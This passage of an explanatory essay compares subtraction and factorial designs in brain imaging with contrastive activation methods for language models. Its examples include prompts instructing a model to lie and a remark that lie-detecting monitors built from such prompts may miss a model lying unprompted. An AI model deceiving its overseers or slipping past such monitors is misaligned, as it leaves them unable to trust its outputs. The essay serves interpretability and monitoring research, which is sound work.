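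Some earlier findings fit this account. Harder non-social tasks suppress activity in these areas more, and the activity returns to its resting level when people finish the task or let their minds wander. Jack, Dawson and colleagues, in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, found that some tasks raised activity in the same areas above its resting level and others lowered it below that level.

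Kubit and Jack then combined the results of many imaging studies. Social reasoning was associated with the angular gyrus, target detection with the neighbouring supramarginal gyrus, and attention shifting with a location between the two. One would expect this intermediate location if researchers had blurred together the end of suppression in one area and real activation in the other. However, it could also belong to an area that does shift attention, and Kubit and Jack call their hypothesis tentative. In Case Western Reserve University's account of the research, Jack said that they had raised "a big question mark" over the attention theory but had not shown it to be false.

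A factorial design does not automatically solve this problem, because every cell of the table could contain some suppression, and a positive difference would then still be ambiguous. As with the misleading decreases that Raichle described, researchers need a measurement at rest to tell the two explanations apart.

Varying the amount of a process can also help. Friston describes an experiment in which people heard letters at different rates and either repeated them or produced words beginning with them. In part of the posterior temporal cortex, activity rose with the rate when people repeated letters and fell with the rate when they came up with their own words. Friston concludes from the fall that each self-generated word must have reduced activity there. A main effect of rate would have averaged the rise and the fall, and so described neither. Phillips notes that this approach works only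 for things that vary continuously, such as rate or word length, and cannot reveal activity that stays the same throughout.

### What factorial designs leave open

Fifteen years after the 1996 critique, Friston and Price called the belief that an activation belongs to the added process "our first misconception". They wrote that factorial designs had become the mainstay of imaging, and that their own unit had hardly used a design with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade. A search of the medical database PubMed found 1,854 brain-imaging papers that mentioned "interaction" and 1,615 that mentioned "subtraction". These counts are weak evidence about designs, since a paper can use either word without using the design. Subtraction is still used. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to measuring brain activity with light, presents it as a useful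 starting point and recommends varying the control conditions to be more confident about what an activation means.

Rebecca Saxe and colleagues argued in 2006 that a full factorial design may use scanning time on conditions of no interest, leaving fewer observations for the ones that matter. Their dispute with Friston's group was about localisers, separate scans run before the main experiment to identify an area, such as one that responds more to faces than to objects. Friston and Henson (2006), in their *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, replied that the extra data make the estimate of random variation more precise. They also argued that using an area identified during one task to interpret another task assumes that its stronger response to faces does not depend on the task. Without testing every combination of stimulus and task, researchers cannot separate that response from the task's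 influence on it. Saxe's complaint is reasonable when a researcher has good grounds to expect no interaction, but those grounds usually have to come from an earlier factorial experiment.

Whether two effects add also depends on the scale. Suppose a conflicting word raises the reaction time from 400 to 600 ms with strong ink and from 800 to 1,200 ms with pale ink. The effects are 200 and 400 ms, so there is an interaction of 200 ms. But conflict multiplies the time by 1.5 in both cases. As Sternberg explains, positive contributions that multiply become additive after taking logarithms, because

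$$\log(u \times v) = \log u + \log v$$

The interaction then disappears. Taking logarithms can also create an interaction, since times of 600, 650, 700 and 750 ms are additive but their logarithms are not. A good reason to prefer milliseconds for reaction times is that the durations of successive steps add up to the total. The choice is less obvious for blood flow, which measures nerve cell activity indirectly.

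Some interactions do not depend on this choice. In the inferotemporal table, naming leaves activity at 50 for shapes and raises it from 54 to 60 for objects. Any rescaling that keeps the numbers in order will still show no effect for shapes and an increase for objects, so no such rescaling can make the effects add. This pattern is therefore much stronger evidence than an interaction between two increases of different sizes. However, it requires the effect for shapes to be exactly zero, and Friston and Henson themselves note that a standard statistical test can fail to find an effect but cannot establish that there is none. The same limitation applies to defending pure insertion on the grounds that a test found no interaction.

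Sternberg says that additive effects on reaction time support the hypothesis that a task consists of successive stages but do not imply it. In the cascade model, for example, a later process starts working on partial results before the earlier one has finished, yet the effects on mean reaction time can still add. Sternberg argues that every alternative known to produce additive effects contains distinct processes that respond to different factors. On this view, additivity is good evidence for separate processes but weaker evidence that they happen one after another.

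Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney had proposed, as a counterexample, a model that produced the Stroop results with a single process. Sternberg checked their simulation and found that the delay from a conflicting word, at five strengths of ink, was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in the model's units. These delays would be equal if the effects were additive, so the model does not show that one process can produce additivity.

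Interactions also matter when researchers damage or remove parts of a system to see what it needs. Friston and Price describe two pathways involved in reading, one through the parietal cortex and the other through the putamen and insula. Damage to only one of them did not impair patients' reading, but a patient with damage to both had difficulty. A researcher who studied only single injuries might therefore conclude that neither pathway matters.

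Friston and Price call this degeneracy, meaning that more than one structure can support the same function. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of damage to two areas, and the two injuries are independent, the chance of a deficit is

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \quad \text{if the task needs both areas}$$

$$p_1 p_2 \quad \text{if either area is enough}$$

If each area independently has a 30% chance of damage, there is a 51% chance that at least one is damaged and a 9% chance that both are. Only cases with damage to both areas can reveal that each could compensate for the loss of the other. Friston and Price once hoped to identify the areas necessary and sufficient for a task by combining scans with studies of patients. They abandoned this goal as misguided because a process may have no single area that it always needs.

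All of these designs depend on how the experimenter chooses and describes the factors. Sternberg gives an example from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two stimuli apart from how willing the observer is to give one answer rather than the other. In experiments with pigeons, the measure of willingness kept changing with the stimuli, as if the two processes were not separate. When researchers used a different factor to control the birds' decisions, the measure showed an approximate separation, so the earlier failure had come from the factor rather than the measure.

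An experimenter can also mislabel a factor. They may vary what they call "naming" and "object recognition" in every combination and compute the interaction correctly, even though the conditions actually differ in effort and attention. Friston and Price say the field needs a cognitive ontology, an agreed account of what the mental processes are and how they relate to brain activity. They call this mapping "a holy grail of cognitive neuroscience".

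## The argument from a prompt difference to a single component

Safety researchers who subtract activations have the same labelling problem as the imaging researchers. To call the difference between the two prompts about Australia's capital "deception", they need five premises:

1. The prompts differ only in the target property, here the instruction to lie.
2. That property engages one process in the model.
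3. The rest of the model's processing is the same for both prompts.
4. The measured difference reflects that process, and not its trigger or its consequences.
5. The same difference appears in other contexts.

Descriptions of the method often state only the first. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, describes representation engineering, a popular version of the method, as using pairs that differ only in the target concept.

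### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is false if anything else differs between the prompts. An extra difference matters only if it affects the activations, but almost everything in a language model's prompt does.

Premise 2 is false if the property engages several separable processes. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, found such a case in Phi-2, a small language model. The prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" were meant to contrast something edible with something that isn't. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, being a pet and temperature, and found that the difference between the prompts contained all three. At layer 20, the difference measured +21 on edibility, −20 on being a pet and +15 on temperature.

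Tuomi then moved the cold-dog activation towards the hot-dog one along each direction, and measured how much of the model's prediction shifted from animal words to food words. Moving along the edibility direction alone shifted 3% of the prediction, and along the pet direction alone 1%, but moving along both shifted 98%. Temperature, a third part of the difference, had no effect. So what looks like one distinction depends on two changes at once. This is one pair in one model, and the directions overlap somewhat, but few prompt pairs are simpler.

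Premise 3 is pure insertion, and a factorial experiment that found an interaction inside the model would refute it.

Premise 4 fails if the difference reflects the word "lie", which triggers the process, or the model's preparation to write "Sydney", which follows from it. A researcher could refute the premise by finding the same difference when a prompt mentions lying but asks for the truth, or when the model gives a wrong answer by mistake.

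The difference between two prompts can mostly reflect the trigger word at one position and the model's response to it at another. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added either an alarming word, such as "bomb", or a harmless one of the same length, such as "garden", to the end of a prompt. At the added word itself, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and the difference hardly predicted whether the model would refuse. A few tokens later, just before the answer, a component common to many alarming words dominated the difference, and this component did predict refusal.

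If premises 2 and 4 were both true, a contrast should find the parts of a model that perform the relevant computation. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested this with a contrast from brain imaging. They compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story involve a false representation, but only the first requires reasoning about someone's mind. In 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, they switched off the 1% of units that such contrasts ranked highest. This did not reduce accuracy significantly more than switching off random units or the lowest-ranked ones.

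Contrasting hard with easy arithmetic identified units that mattered more for the belief tasks than those identified with the belief stories. Ten stories per condition is very few, and Jamaa and colleagues recommend a broader set. Still, their results show that units can respond differently to two conditions without being the ones the task depends on.

Premise 5 is false if the difference changes with the context. Tuomi compared literal and metaphorical uses of four adjectives, such as "cold ice" and "a cold reception" at a party. The difference for "cold" pointed towards words about mood, the one for "bright" towards words about intelligence, and the one for "sharp" towards words about tone of voice. Each was fairly stable across sentences that used the same adjective, so a researcher who studied only "cold" might have wrongly labelled the difference "figurative language".

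Zhang and colleagues measured how much the difference depends on context by combining 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Just before the answer, 30% of the difference (measured by its squared length) was common to all prompts and words, 32% depended on the prompt, 15% on the words, and 23% on the particular combination. A difference computed from one prompt and one pair of words would therefore mostly reflect those choices. But the common part also appeared in prompts and words not used to compute it, where 95% of the differences pointed at least partly in the same direction.

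### Pairs that look minimal

The easiest pairs to write are sentences such as "an engineer is young" and "an engineer is old", from *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. Even for single words, though, *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) calls it "non-trivial" to ensure that only one clear concept changes. The pairs that matter for safety are harder. Here are three ways to make a small edit, with what else is likely to change:

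| | Adding "not" | Asking for a lie | Replacing a harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "I talk about weddings" / "I don't talk about weddings" | "Tell the truth…" / "Tell a lie…" | "How do I make a bomb?" / "How do I make a cake?" |
| Length | At least one extra token | Same number of words, perhaps not of tokens | Differs if one word splits into more tokens |
| Tone | From neutral to reluctant | From neutral to faintly improper | From threatening to friendly |
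| Topic | Weddings in both | Adds deception to geography | From weapons to baking |
| Likely next token | A reason or an alternative becomes likelier | "Canberra" or one of many wrong cities | The start of a refusal or of a recipe |

The wedding sentences come from *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026), which gives them as an example of the usual approach. Because both sentences mention weddings, the subtraction can remove part of the concept the researcher wanted and leave the difference between affirming and denying. Wybitul and colleagues instead subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words, to keep the peculiarities of particular prompts out of the result. However, Tuomi found that subtracting a general average cancels less of the shared processing than subtracting a matched prompt does.

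The instruction to lie has a different problem. The question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the model may be less certain of its next word when it lies, and the difference could reflect that uncertainty. Telling the model which false answer to give would fix this, but then the model would only have to copy a word from the prompt. The harmful word changes the topic as well as the harm, so no harmless request can match a request about making a bomb in everything but the danger. Zhang and colleagues kept the original request in both prompts by adding the word at the end, but "bomb" and "garden" still introduce different topics.

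Even side effects that seem minor can change the activations substantially. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that changing "The" to "the" at the start of "The hot dog was" produced a difference with a length of about 40 at layer 20, compared with about 68 for changing "hot" to "cold". The capital letter has such a large effect because it is in the first token, whose activation is about twenty times as long as the others, which magnifies any change there. Tuomi therefore recommends putting a few shared words before the edit.

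The word at which the researcher reads the activation also matters. In another test, the prompts described reading a novel or watching a lecture, and both ended by calling it "dull". When one prompt ended in "boring" instead, the difference at layer 1 was 30 units long, compared with 3 to 5 when the final words matched. Tuomi also identified the words that each difference made more likely. These were about novels and lectures when the final words matched, but with "boring" and "dull" they were mostly suffixes such as "ly" and "ers" until the last few layers.

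Finally, the difference depends on what the model is about to write. Phi-2 predicted "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", and the difference at "Japan" favoured words about places or money. One token later, at "is", the difference favoured answers, such as "Tokyo" or "yen". Tuomi advises reading the activation where both prompts predict the same next token. For the Australian pair, that rules out the last token before the answer, because the answers differ. In a chat, the question mark might work, since the same formatting marker follows it in both prompts.

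Even deliberate balancing can leave differences in topic, style or length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns.

### What averaging removes

Researchers often average over many prompt pairs to deal with differences that matching didn't remove. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses many pairs to isolate what is consistently associated with the concept. Averaging does this, but the result may be something consistently associated with lying rather than lying itself.

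Suppose that lying moves an activation by $t = (4, 0)$, and that an alarming word such as "deceive" moves it by $w = (0, 5)$, whether or not the model lies. Every pair has the alarming word in exactly one of its two prompts. If the word is in the lying prompt, the difference is (4, 5), and if it is in the honest prompt, the difference is (4, −5). When a share $p$ of the pairs have it in the lying prompt, the average difference is

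$$d = t + (2p - 1)\,w + \bar{e}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of everything peculiar to individual pairs. Ignoring $\bar{e}$, the result depends on $p$ as follows:

| Pairs with the alarming word in the lying prompt | Direction |
|---|---|
| Half | (4, 0) |
| Three quarters | (4, 2.5) |
| All | (4, 5) |

Adding pairs shrinks $\bar{e}$ in proportion to the square root of their number, so it is about a tenth as large with 100 pairs as with one. The middle term does not depend on the number of pairs, so a researcher with 10,000 pairs, three quarters of them with the alarming word on the lying side, still gets (4, 2.5).

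The wording part disappears from the average difference only if it is on average the same on both sides, as it is when the wording varies independently of the target. A factorial design ensures this by using both kinds of wording with both instructions. If the researcher varies the alarming words but uses them only in the lying prompt, with half adding (0, 2) and half adding (0, 8), the average is still (4, 5). The example also assumes that the two parts add. If an alarming word has a different effect when the model is lying, balancing gives the effect of lying averaged over the wordings, like the main effect in the Stroop table.

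Ong and colleagues check their directions by extracting the differences again and comparing the new average with the stored one. This catches mistakes in the construction, but it doesn't reveal a confound present in every pair, because the confound would affect both averages.

Tuomi tried to isolate edibility by averaging the differences between "hot dog" and each of "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog". Anger, size and being a pet vary across these comparisons, so they partly cancel. In two other models, averaging over five such comparisons raised the highest-ranked food word in the difference from 17th to 3rd in one model and from 60th to 20th in the other. But every comparison is also between a food and a living animal, so the average keeps that contrast along with edibility. Tuomi acknowledges that the result may be a bundle of features that occur together.

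The same limit has a mathematical version. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) considers a method that has recovered only mixtures of the vectors for several concepts. Separating the vectors requires, for every concept, pairs that vary in that concept alone, which is the same requirement as premise 1.

### Models compared with brains

A language model is much better suited to subtraction than a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists some of the advantages: researchers can see every weight and activation, replace one activation with another, delete whole layers, and design experiments without having to work around noisy recordings. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the measurements are as precise as the computer's arithmetic. Unlike the people in the verb experiment, a model also does not improve with practice,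 because running it does not change its weights.

Researchers can rerun a model exactly, but only under controlled conditions. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a model on a shared server gives users varying results even though each step of the computation is deterministic. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab traced most of the variation to the number of requests the server processes together, which affects the order of the additions. With software that removes this dependence, 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B gave bit-for-bit identical outputs, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. *DiFR* (2025) adds that some models send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, and that other people's requests can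 influence which ones. Researchers can avoid most of this variation by running both prompts on the same machine with the same software and batch size.

Because of this precision, almost any edit to a prompt produces a detectable change in the model's later activations, so finding a difference is no evidence that the target property caused it. In a brain scan, a difference larger than the noise is at least evidence that the tasks affected the brain differently.

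Models have another advantage that no brain offers: everything before the first difference between two prompts is identical, like the word "Tell" in the Australian pair. The reason is clear in the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, where the activation $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ changes in two steps:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\!\left(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\!\left(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

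Here $h_{1:i}$ covers positions 1 to $i$, and neither step uses any later position. Premise 3 is therefore true by construction for the tokens before the edit.

From the edit onwards, even a word that both prompts share may have different activations. The word "dog" is the same in Tuomi's two prompts, so the difference in its activations starts at zero. By layer 1, attention has brought in information from the previous word, and the difference favours "hot" and "molten".

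Tokens are also harder to match when the prompts differ in length. Adding "not" moves every later word along by one token, so the tenth token of one prompt may correspond to the eleventh of the other. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) matches words instead of positions, so if a prefix adds $m$ tokens, token $i$ in the original corresponds to token $i + m$ in the longer prompt. The matched words still have different positions, which can affect their activations. The prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describe different periods of time and amounts of money, which take different numbers of tokens. The researchers lined up the section headings and estimated the positions in between, so some matches are approximate.

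The safest solution is to discard pairs of unequal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, kept only sets of real and invented names in which both the names and the whole prompts had the same number of tokens. It also required the names to make a measurable difference to the answer, and 168 sets met both requirements. Equal length isn't always enough, because the same position may play different roles in prompts that don't follow a common template (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025).

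*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that researchers can struggle to find a satisfying explanation of how a network works even when they know all of its low-level details.

### What an impure direction is good for

Many people who use these directions do not need the five premises. Someone who wants to detect lies or make a model less inclined to flatter its users only needs a direction that works well enough, even if it isn't pure, and they can test directly whether it works.

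There is decent evidence that such directions work. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 2, how far their directions shifted sentences from the original word to the related one. The average was 0.66 for sentences that suggested the original word and 0.18 for unrelated ones, so the effect was modest but fairly selective. Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering for a short span, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

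For detection, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, had an AI agent build detectors by subtracting averages. They included "hard negatives", texts on the same topic that avoid the concept. For the data format JSON, these included code that handles data structures but never refers to JSON. On the hard negatives, the agent's AUROC was 0.10 higher than that of a language model trained to answer questions about activations. This is a good test because a detector that had learned only the topic would fail it, but each concept had only two to eight hard negatives.

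*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* explains why steering can succeed without a unique direction. The later layers may be almost insensitive to some changes in an activation. Adding such a change to a steering vector gives a different vector with nearly the same effect on the output. The researchers extracted two vectors for each of five traits, one from the mean difference and one from the main axis of variation. In one case the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 (1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions), but their effects on the text differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the effects would also be similar if neither vector did much. But if two such different vectors can have the same effect, successful steering with one does not show that it is the model's own representation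 of the trait.

The usefulness defence therefore covers claims about performance but not claims about how the model works. A performance claim might be that a score separates lies from honest answers on a certain kind of prompt, or that adding a vector makes answers more formal with known side effects. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between information that is present in a system and information that the system uses. In human vision, for example, researchers can read the category of an object from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. A successful detector shows only that the information is present. Even successful steering does not show what operation the model performs with that information.

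A perfect score after steering can support the wrong explanation. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered that the statement followed, even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". They subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average activation on successes, then steered the model with the difference. Steering raised its accuracy on the contradictions from zero to 100%.

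The vector might have improved the model's reasoning, or it might just have made the word "contradiction" more likely, which would also have produced 100% accuracy. So Yuan and Vlachos applied it to questions where the statement did follow, and the Llama model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. A Qwen model with its own vector improved on such questions, from a low 45.2% to 74.2%, and made fewer false claims of contradiction. The Llama vector did not improve the model's reasoning, though it is useful to someone who already knows that every answer should be "contradiction".

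Detectors have a similar limit, as the example with the alarming word shows. Suppose an honest prompt without the word has the activation (0, 0). With the direction (4, 2.5), a lying prompt without the word scores 16 and an honest prompt with it scores 12.5, so the detector ranks them correctly even though its direction partly reflects the word. With (4, 5), the scores are 16 and 25, and the ranking is wrong. That detector would still perfectly separate the pairs used to build it, with scores of 41 and 0. A monitor built from prompts that order a model to lie could fail in the same way when a model lies unprompted, because the conversation may not contain any alarming word.

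## Do the effects of prompt changes add up inside language models?

In the example with the alarming word, we assumed that the effect of the word and the effect of lying add. A factorial design can test whether two effects add inside a model by measuring activations instead of reaction times. Several studies from 2026 did this or something close to it, though with personas, months, facts and parts of speech instead of lies.

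### Why the architecture allows both answers

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes as a shared channel of separate contributions. The step that turns the stream's final vector into scores for the next token is also linear, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). If two prompt changes altered the outputs of entirely different components, their effects on the final vector would add exactly.

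But each component reads what earlier ones wrote. In the notation of *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026), $g_i(h)$ is the update that layer $i$ adds to the vector $h$. A later layer $j$ then adds

$$g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) = g_j(h) + \delta_{ij}(h)$$

where $g_j(h)$ is what it would have added without layer $i$, and $\delta_{ij}(h)$ is the difference that layer $i$ made. If $\delta_{ij}$ were always zero, a deep model would be little more than a pile of independent edits. Interactions between prompt changes can arise through the same term, when one change affects what layer $i$ writes and the other affects how layer $j$ responds.

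Later computation can matter a great deal even when only one direction is added. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) reports adding a direction to the activations of two small models and tracking how closely the activations then matched certain target words. At the layer where the direction was added, the addition itself accounted for the whole increase in the match, but five to eleven layers later, all of the increase came from the model's own processing.

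Each kind of step has its own way of breaking additivity. Attention weights sum to one, so a prompt change that draws attention to one word takes it from the others. Normalisation, which rescales the vector before each step, roughly divides it by its length. A vector (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), but if another prompt change adds 4 to the second number, the first shrinks to 3/5, or 0.6. Feed-forward networks contain units that respond only above a threshold. Imagine a unit that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and two prompt changes that each raise the input by 2:

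| Input without either change | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The same unit gives an interaction from one starting point and perfect additivity from the other.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, observed this in small networks trained on invented languages. In some of the languages, the effects of a word and its grammatical class added, yet networks with thresholded units still developed a tiny interaction between them. It was statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the roughly 5% expected from false positives alone. Purely linear networks could not develop an interaction, because a linear function of additive inputs is additive.

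There is also a mathematical reason to expect the effects of small changes to roughly add up. For a smooth function, halving two small changes about halves each one's effect but cuts their interaction to about a quarter. This may be why the effects of many weak cues add up. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) varied many irrelevant details of prompts, such as the animals in a list, and found that an additive formula typically explained about 75% of the variation in the log-odds between two answers. The effects of changing parts of the model can also add up. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) switched off groups of attention heads in different combinations. Allowing for interactions between the groups raised the share of variation explained only from 57.2% to 57.8%, so these interactions accounted for little of the variation that the additive formula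 left unexplained.

### Combining a persona with a task

A change of persona or task is not small. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the two add up in prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". For every persona and task, Xu used four prompts:

| | Baseline task | Chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline persona | $h_{BB}$ | $h_{BY}$ |
| Chosen persona | $h_{XB}$ | $h_{XY}$ |

Each $h$ is the activation at a given layer and token position. The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person" and the baseline task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision. So Xu replaced one persona or task with another and never added one to an empty prompt, which is closer to Sternberg's method than to Donders's. The effect of the persona is $\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}$, the effect of the task is $\Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}$, and their combined effect is $\Delta_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}$.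 The interaction is

$$\text{Inter} = \Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y = h_{XY} - h_{XB} - h_{BY} + h_{BB}$$

This is the calculation from the Stroop table, done on whole vectors.

Xu then ran the combined prompt, replaced one activation with the additive prediction $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$, and let the model continue. This removes the interaction at that point. Xu measured the effect by comparing the model's predictions for the next ten tokens with and without the replacement, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. Xu treats the predictions as essentially undisturbed if the divergence is below about 0.1.

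The first experiment combined four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks. These are the median divergences in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google:

| Layer | Last token of the prompt | First token of the answer | Second token of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |

By layer 18, the divergence at the last prompt token reached 1.371. The divergence rose less in two small Qwen models, from 0.022 to 0.065 in one and from 0.031 to 0.074 in the other. Xu repeated the test with eight long persona descriptions and six tasks. In Gemma, the divergence at the last prompt token rose from 0.072 at layer 10 to 0.518 at layer 18. Xu concludes that persona and task combine additively in the early and middle layers, close to where the answer begins.

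The figures for the answer tokens need some caution because Xu followed all four prompts with the same answer, which the model had given to the combined prompt. This kept the positions comparable, but it meant that even the baseline prompts were followed by words generated for the persona and the task, which would tend to make the four activations more alike.

### Can later layers repair the damage?

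Divergence may also be low in the early layers because later layers can correct errors from the substitution. The substitution alters one position, so attention in every later layer can still read the persona's description elsewhere in the prompt. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and many more of them remain after an error at layer 6 than after one at layer 18. Divergence would therefore rise with depth even if the effects were equally additive at every layer.

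The interaction may also be small early on because little information about persona or task has reached the final token. If the four prompts end in the same token, its vector starts out the same in all of them, so the interaction starts at zero.

A control could help to separate these explanations. Xu could have substituted $h_{BB}$, which contains neither the chosen persona nor the chosen task. If that had also left the predictions intact at layer 6, the low divergence there would not be evidence of additivity. Xu does not report this comparison for the divergences, but a second experiment included something similar. It counted how many of 24 outputs contained words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for a software engineer. Both interventions took place at layer 14, on the last prompt token:

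| Condition | Outputs with a persona word | Different persona words per output |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 16 (66.7%) | 1.21 |
| Additive prediction substituted | 14 (58.3%) | 0.92 |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 (62.5%) | 0.96 |
| Persona description removed from the prompt | 1 (4.2%) | 0.08 |

The experiment can't support additivity, although Xu presents the second row as confirmation that the additive prediction preserves the persona. Subtracting the persona effect preserved the persona just as well, even though Xu had expected the subtraction to make the persona words much rarer. The experiment does show that the model gets the persona from the description itself, which is how Xu explains the third row.

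In another experiment, Xu kept the model from rereading the long persona description by replacing it with "a thoughtful person". With no activations inserted, the median divergence from the full prompt's predictions was 3.05. Inserting the true combined activation from the full prompt at layer 14 lowered it to 2.64, and inserting the additive prediction there lowered it to 2.84. So even the correct activation closed only about 13% of the gap, and the additive prediction closed about half that. Inserting the additive prediction at up to nine layers at once did not help. The last-token activations that Xu tested for additivity therefore account for only a small part of the persona's effect.

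The geometry is informative because it does not depend on later layers. At layer 14, the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects had a median cosine similarity of 0.874 at the last prompt token. That sounds close, but it leaves room for a large interaction. The part of the combined effect at right angles to the sum has a relative length of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.874^2} \approx 0.49$$

so the interaction must be at least about half as long as the combined effect. The sum points in broadly the right direction and still misses a good deal.

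### Splitting activations into main effects and interactions

Xu's formula measures everything from one baseline, so a different baseline persona could give a different interaction. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses averages over all combinations. Its method, functional analysis of variance, splits each activation into an overall mean, a part for each factor alone, and a part for each combination of factors.

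The Stroop table from earlier shows how it works. The four times were 600, 650, 700 and 810 ms, with a mean of 690. Pale ink contributes +65 and strong ink −65, while a conflicting word contributes +40 and a matching one −40. For a conflicting word in pale ink, this leaves 15 ms:

$$810 = 690 + 65 + 40 + 15$$

The 15 ms is a quarter of the 60 ms interaction because the method spreads the interaction evenly over the four cells. The parts are uncorrelated across the table, so their squares add up to the total variation. The interaction accounts for 15² / (65² + 40² + 15²), or 3.7%, of that total.

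Arora and colleagues applied this to prompts with three months in them. A typical prompt states that a conference runs from January to March, and that this is the same length of time as from May to the month the model must supply, which is July. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the three months, numbered around the year, the answer is $C + B - A$. They ran all 1,728 combinations and split the activation at the last token into

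$$\phi(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $h_A$ is the average activation for a given first month minus $\mu$, and $h_{AB}$ is what a given pair of months adds beyond the months' separate effects. The last term, $h_{ABC}$, is whatever remains. The equation is exact whether or not the effects are additive, so it can be used to measure how far additivity holds.

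This task requires a model to create interactions. If we fix any one or two of the three months, all twelve answers remain equally common across the prompts. The single-month and pairwise terms therefore cannot contain the answer, so any part of the activation organised by the answer must be in $h_{ABC}$.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the interaction between the first two months ($h_{AB}$) peaked at layer 15 and reflected the gap between them. The three-way interaction ($h_{ABC}$) grew sharply around layers 17 and 18 and became organised by the answer. Arora and colleagues then subtracted one term at a time. This kind of deletion had little effect in Xu's early layers, but here accuracy fell steeply when they deleted $h_{AB}$ at around layer 15 or $h_{ABC}$ at layer 18 or later. Deleting $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 also largely prevented the later growth of $h_{ABC}$, so the model seems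 to compute the gap first and then apply it to the third month. The order was the same in all seven models they tested, and with weekdays, musical notes and, where the tokens allowed it, hours.

They also replaced the whole activation with the mean plus a single term. When that term was $h_{ABC}$, doing this after layer 17 gave better accuracy than leaving the model unchanged. The additive terms, which a subtraction method would have treated as the main result, were apparently reducing accuracy.

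Unlike Xu's, this experiment included a control that replaced an activation with the mean alone, which removed all information about the particular months. Before about layer 14, the model recovered by retrieving that information from the prompt again. A harmless substitution in the early layers is therefore weak evidence about what the activation contained.

An interaction can also become a main effect if the researcher describes the factors differently. Arora and colleagues steered the model using the average activation for one gap minus the average for another, and the answer shifted as expected. That difference is an ordinary difference-in-means direction, with "gap" as the target property. To relabel an interaction this way, as in Friston's example of sight and sound, the researcher has to know which relation matters. The full decomposition also soon needs a large number of prompts,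 and adding a fourth month would raise the total to 20,736.

### Facts, question formats and words

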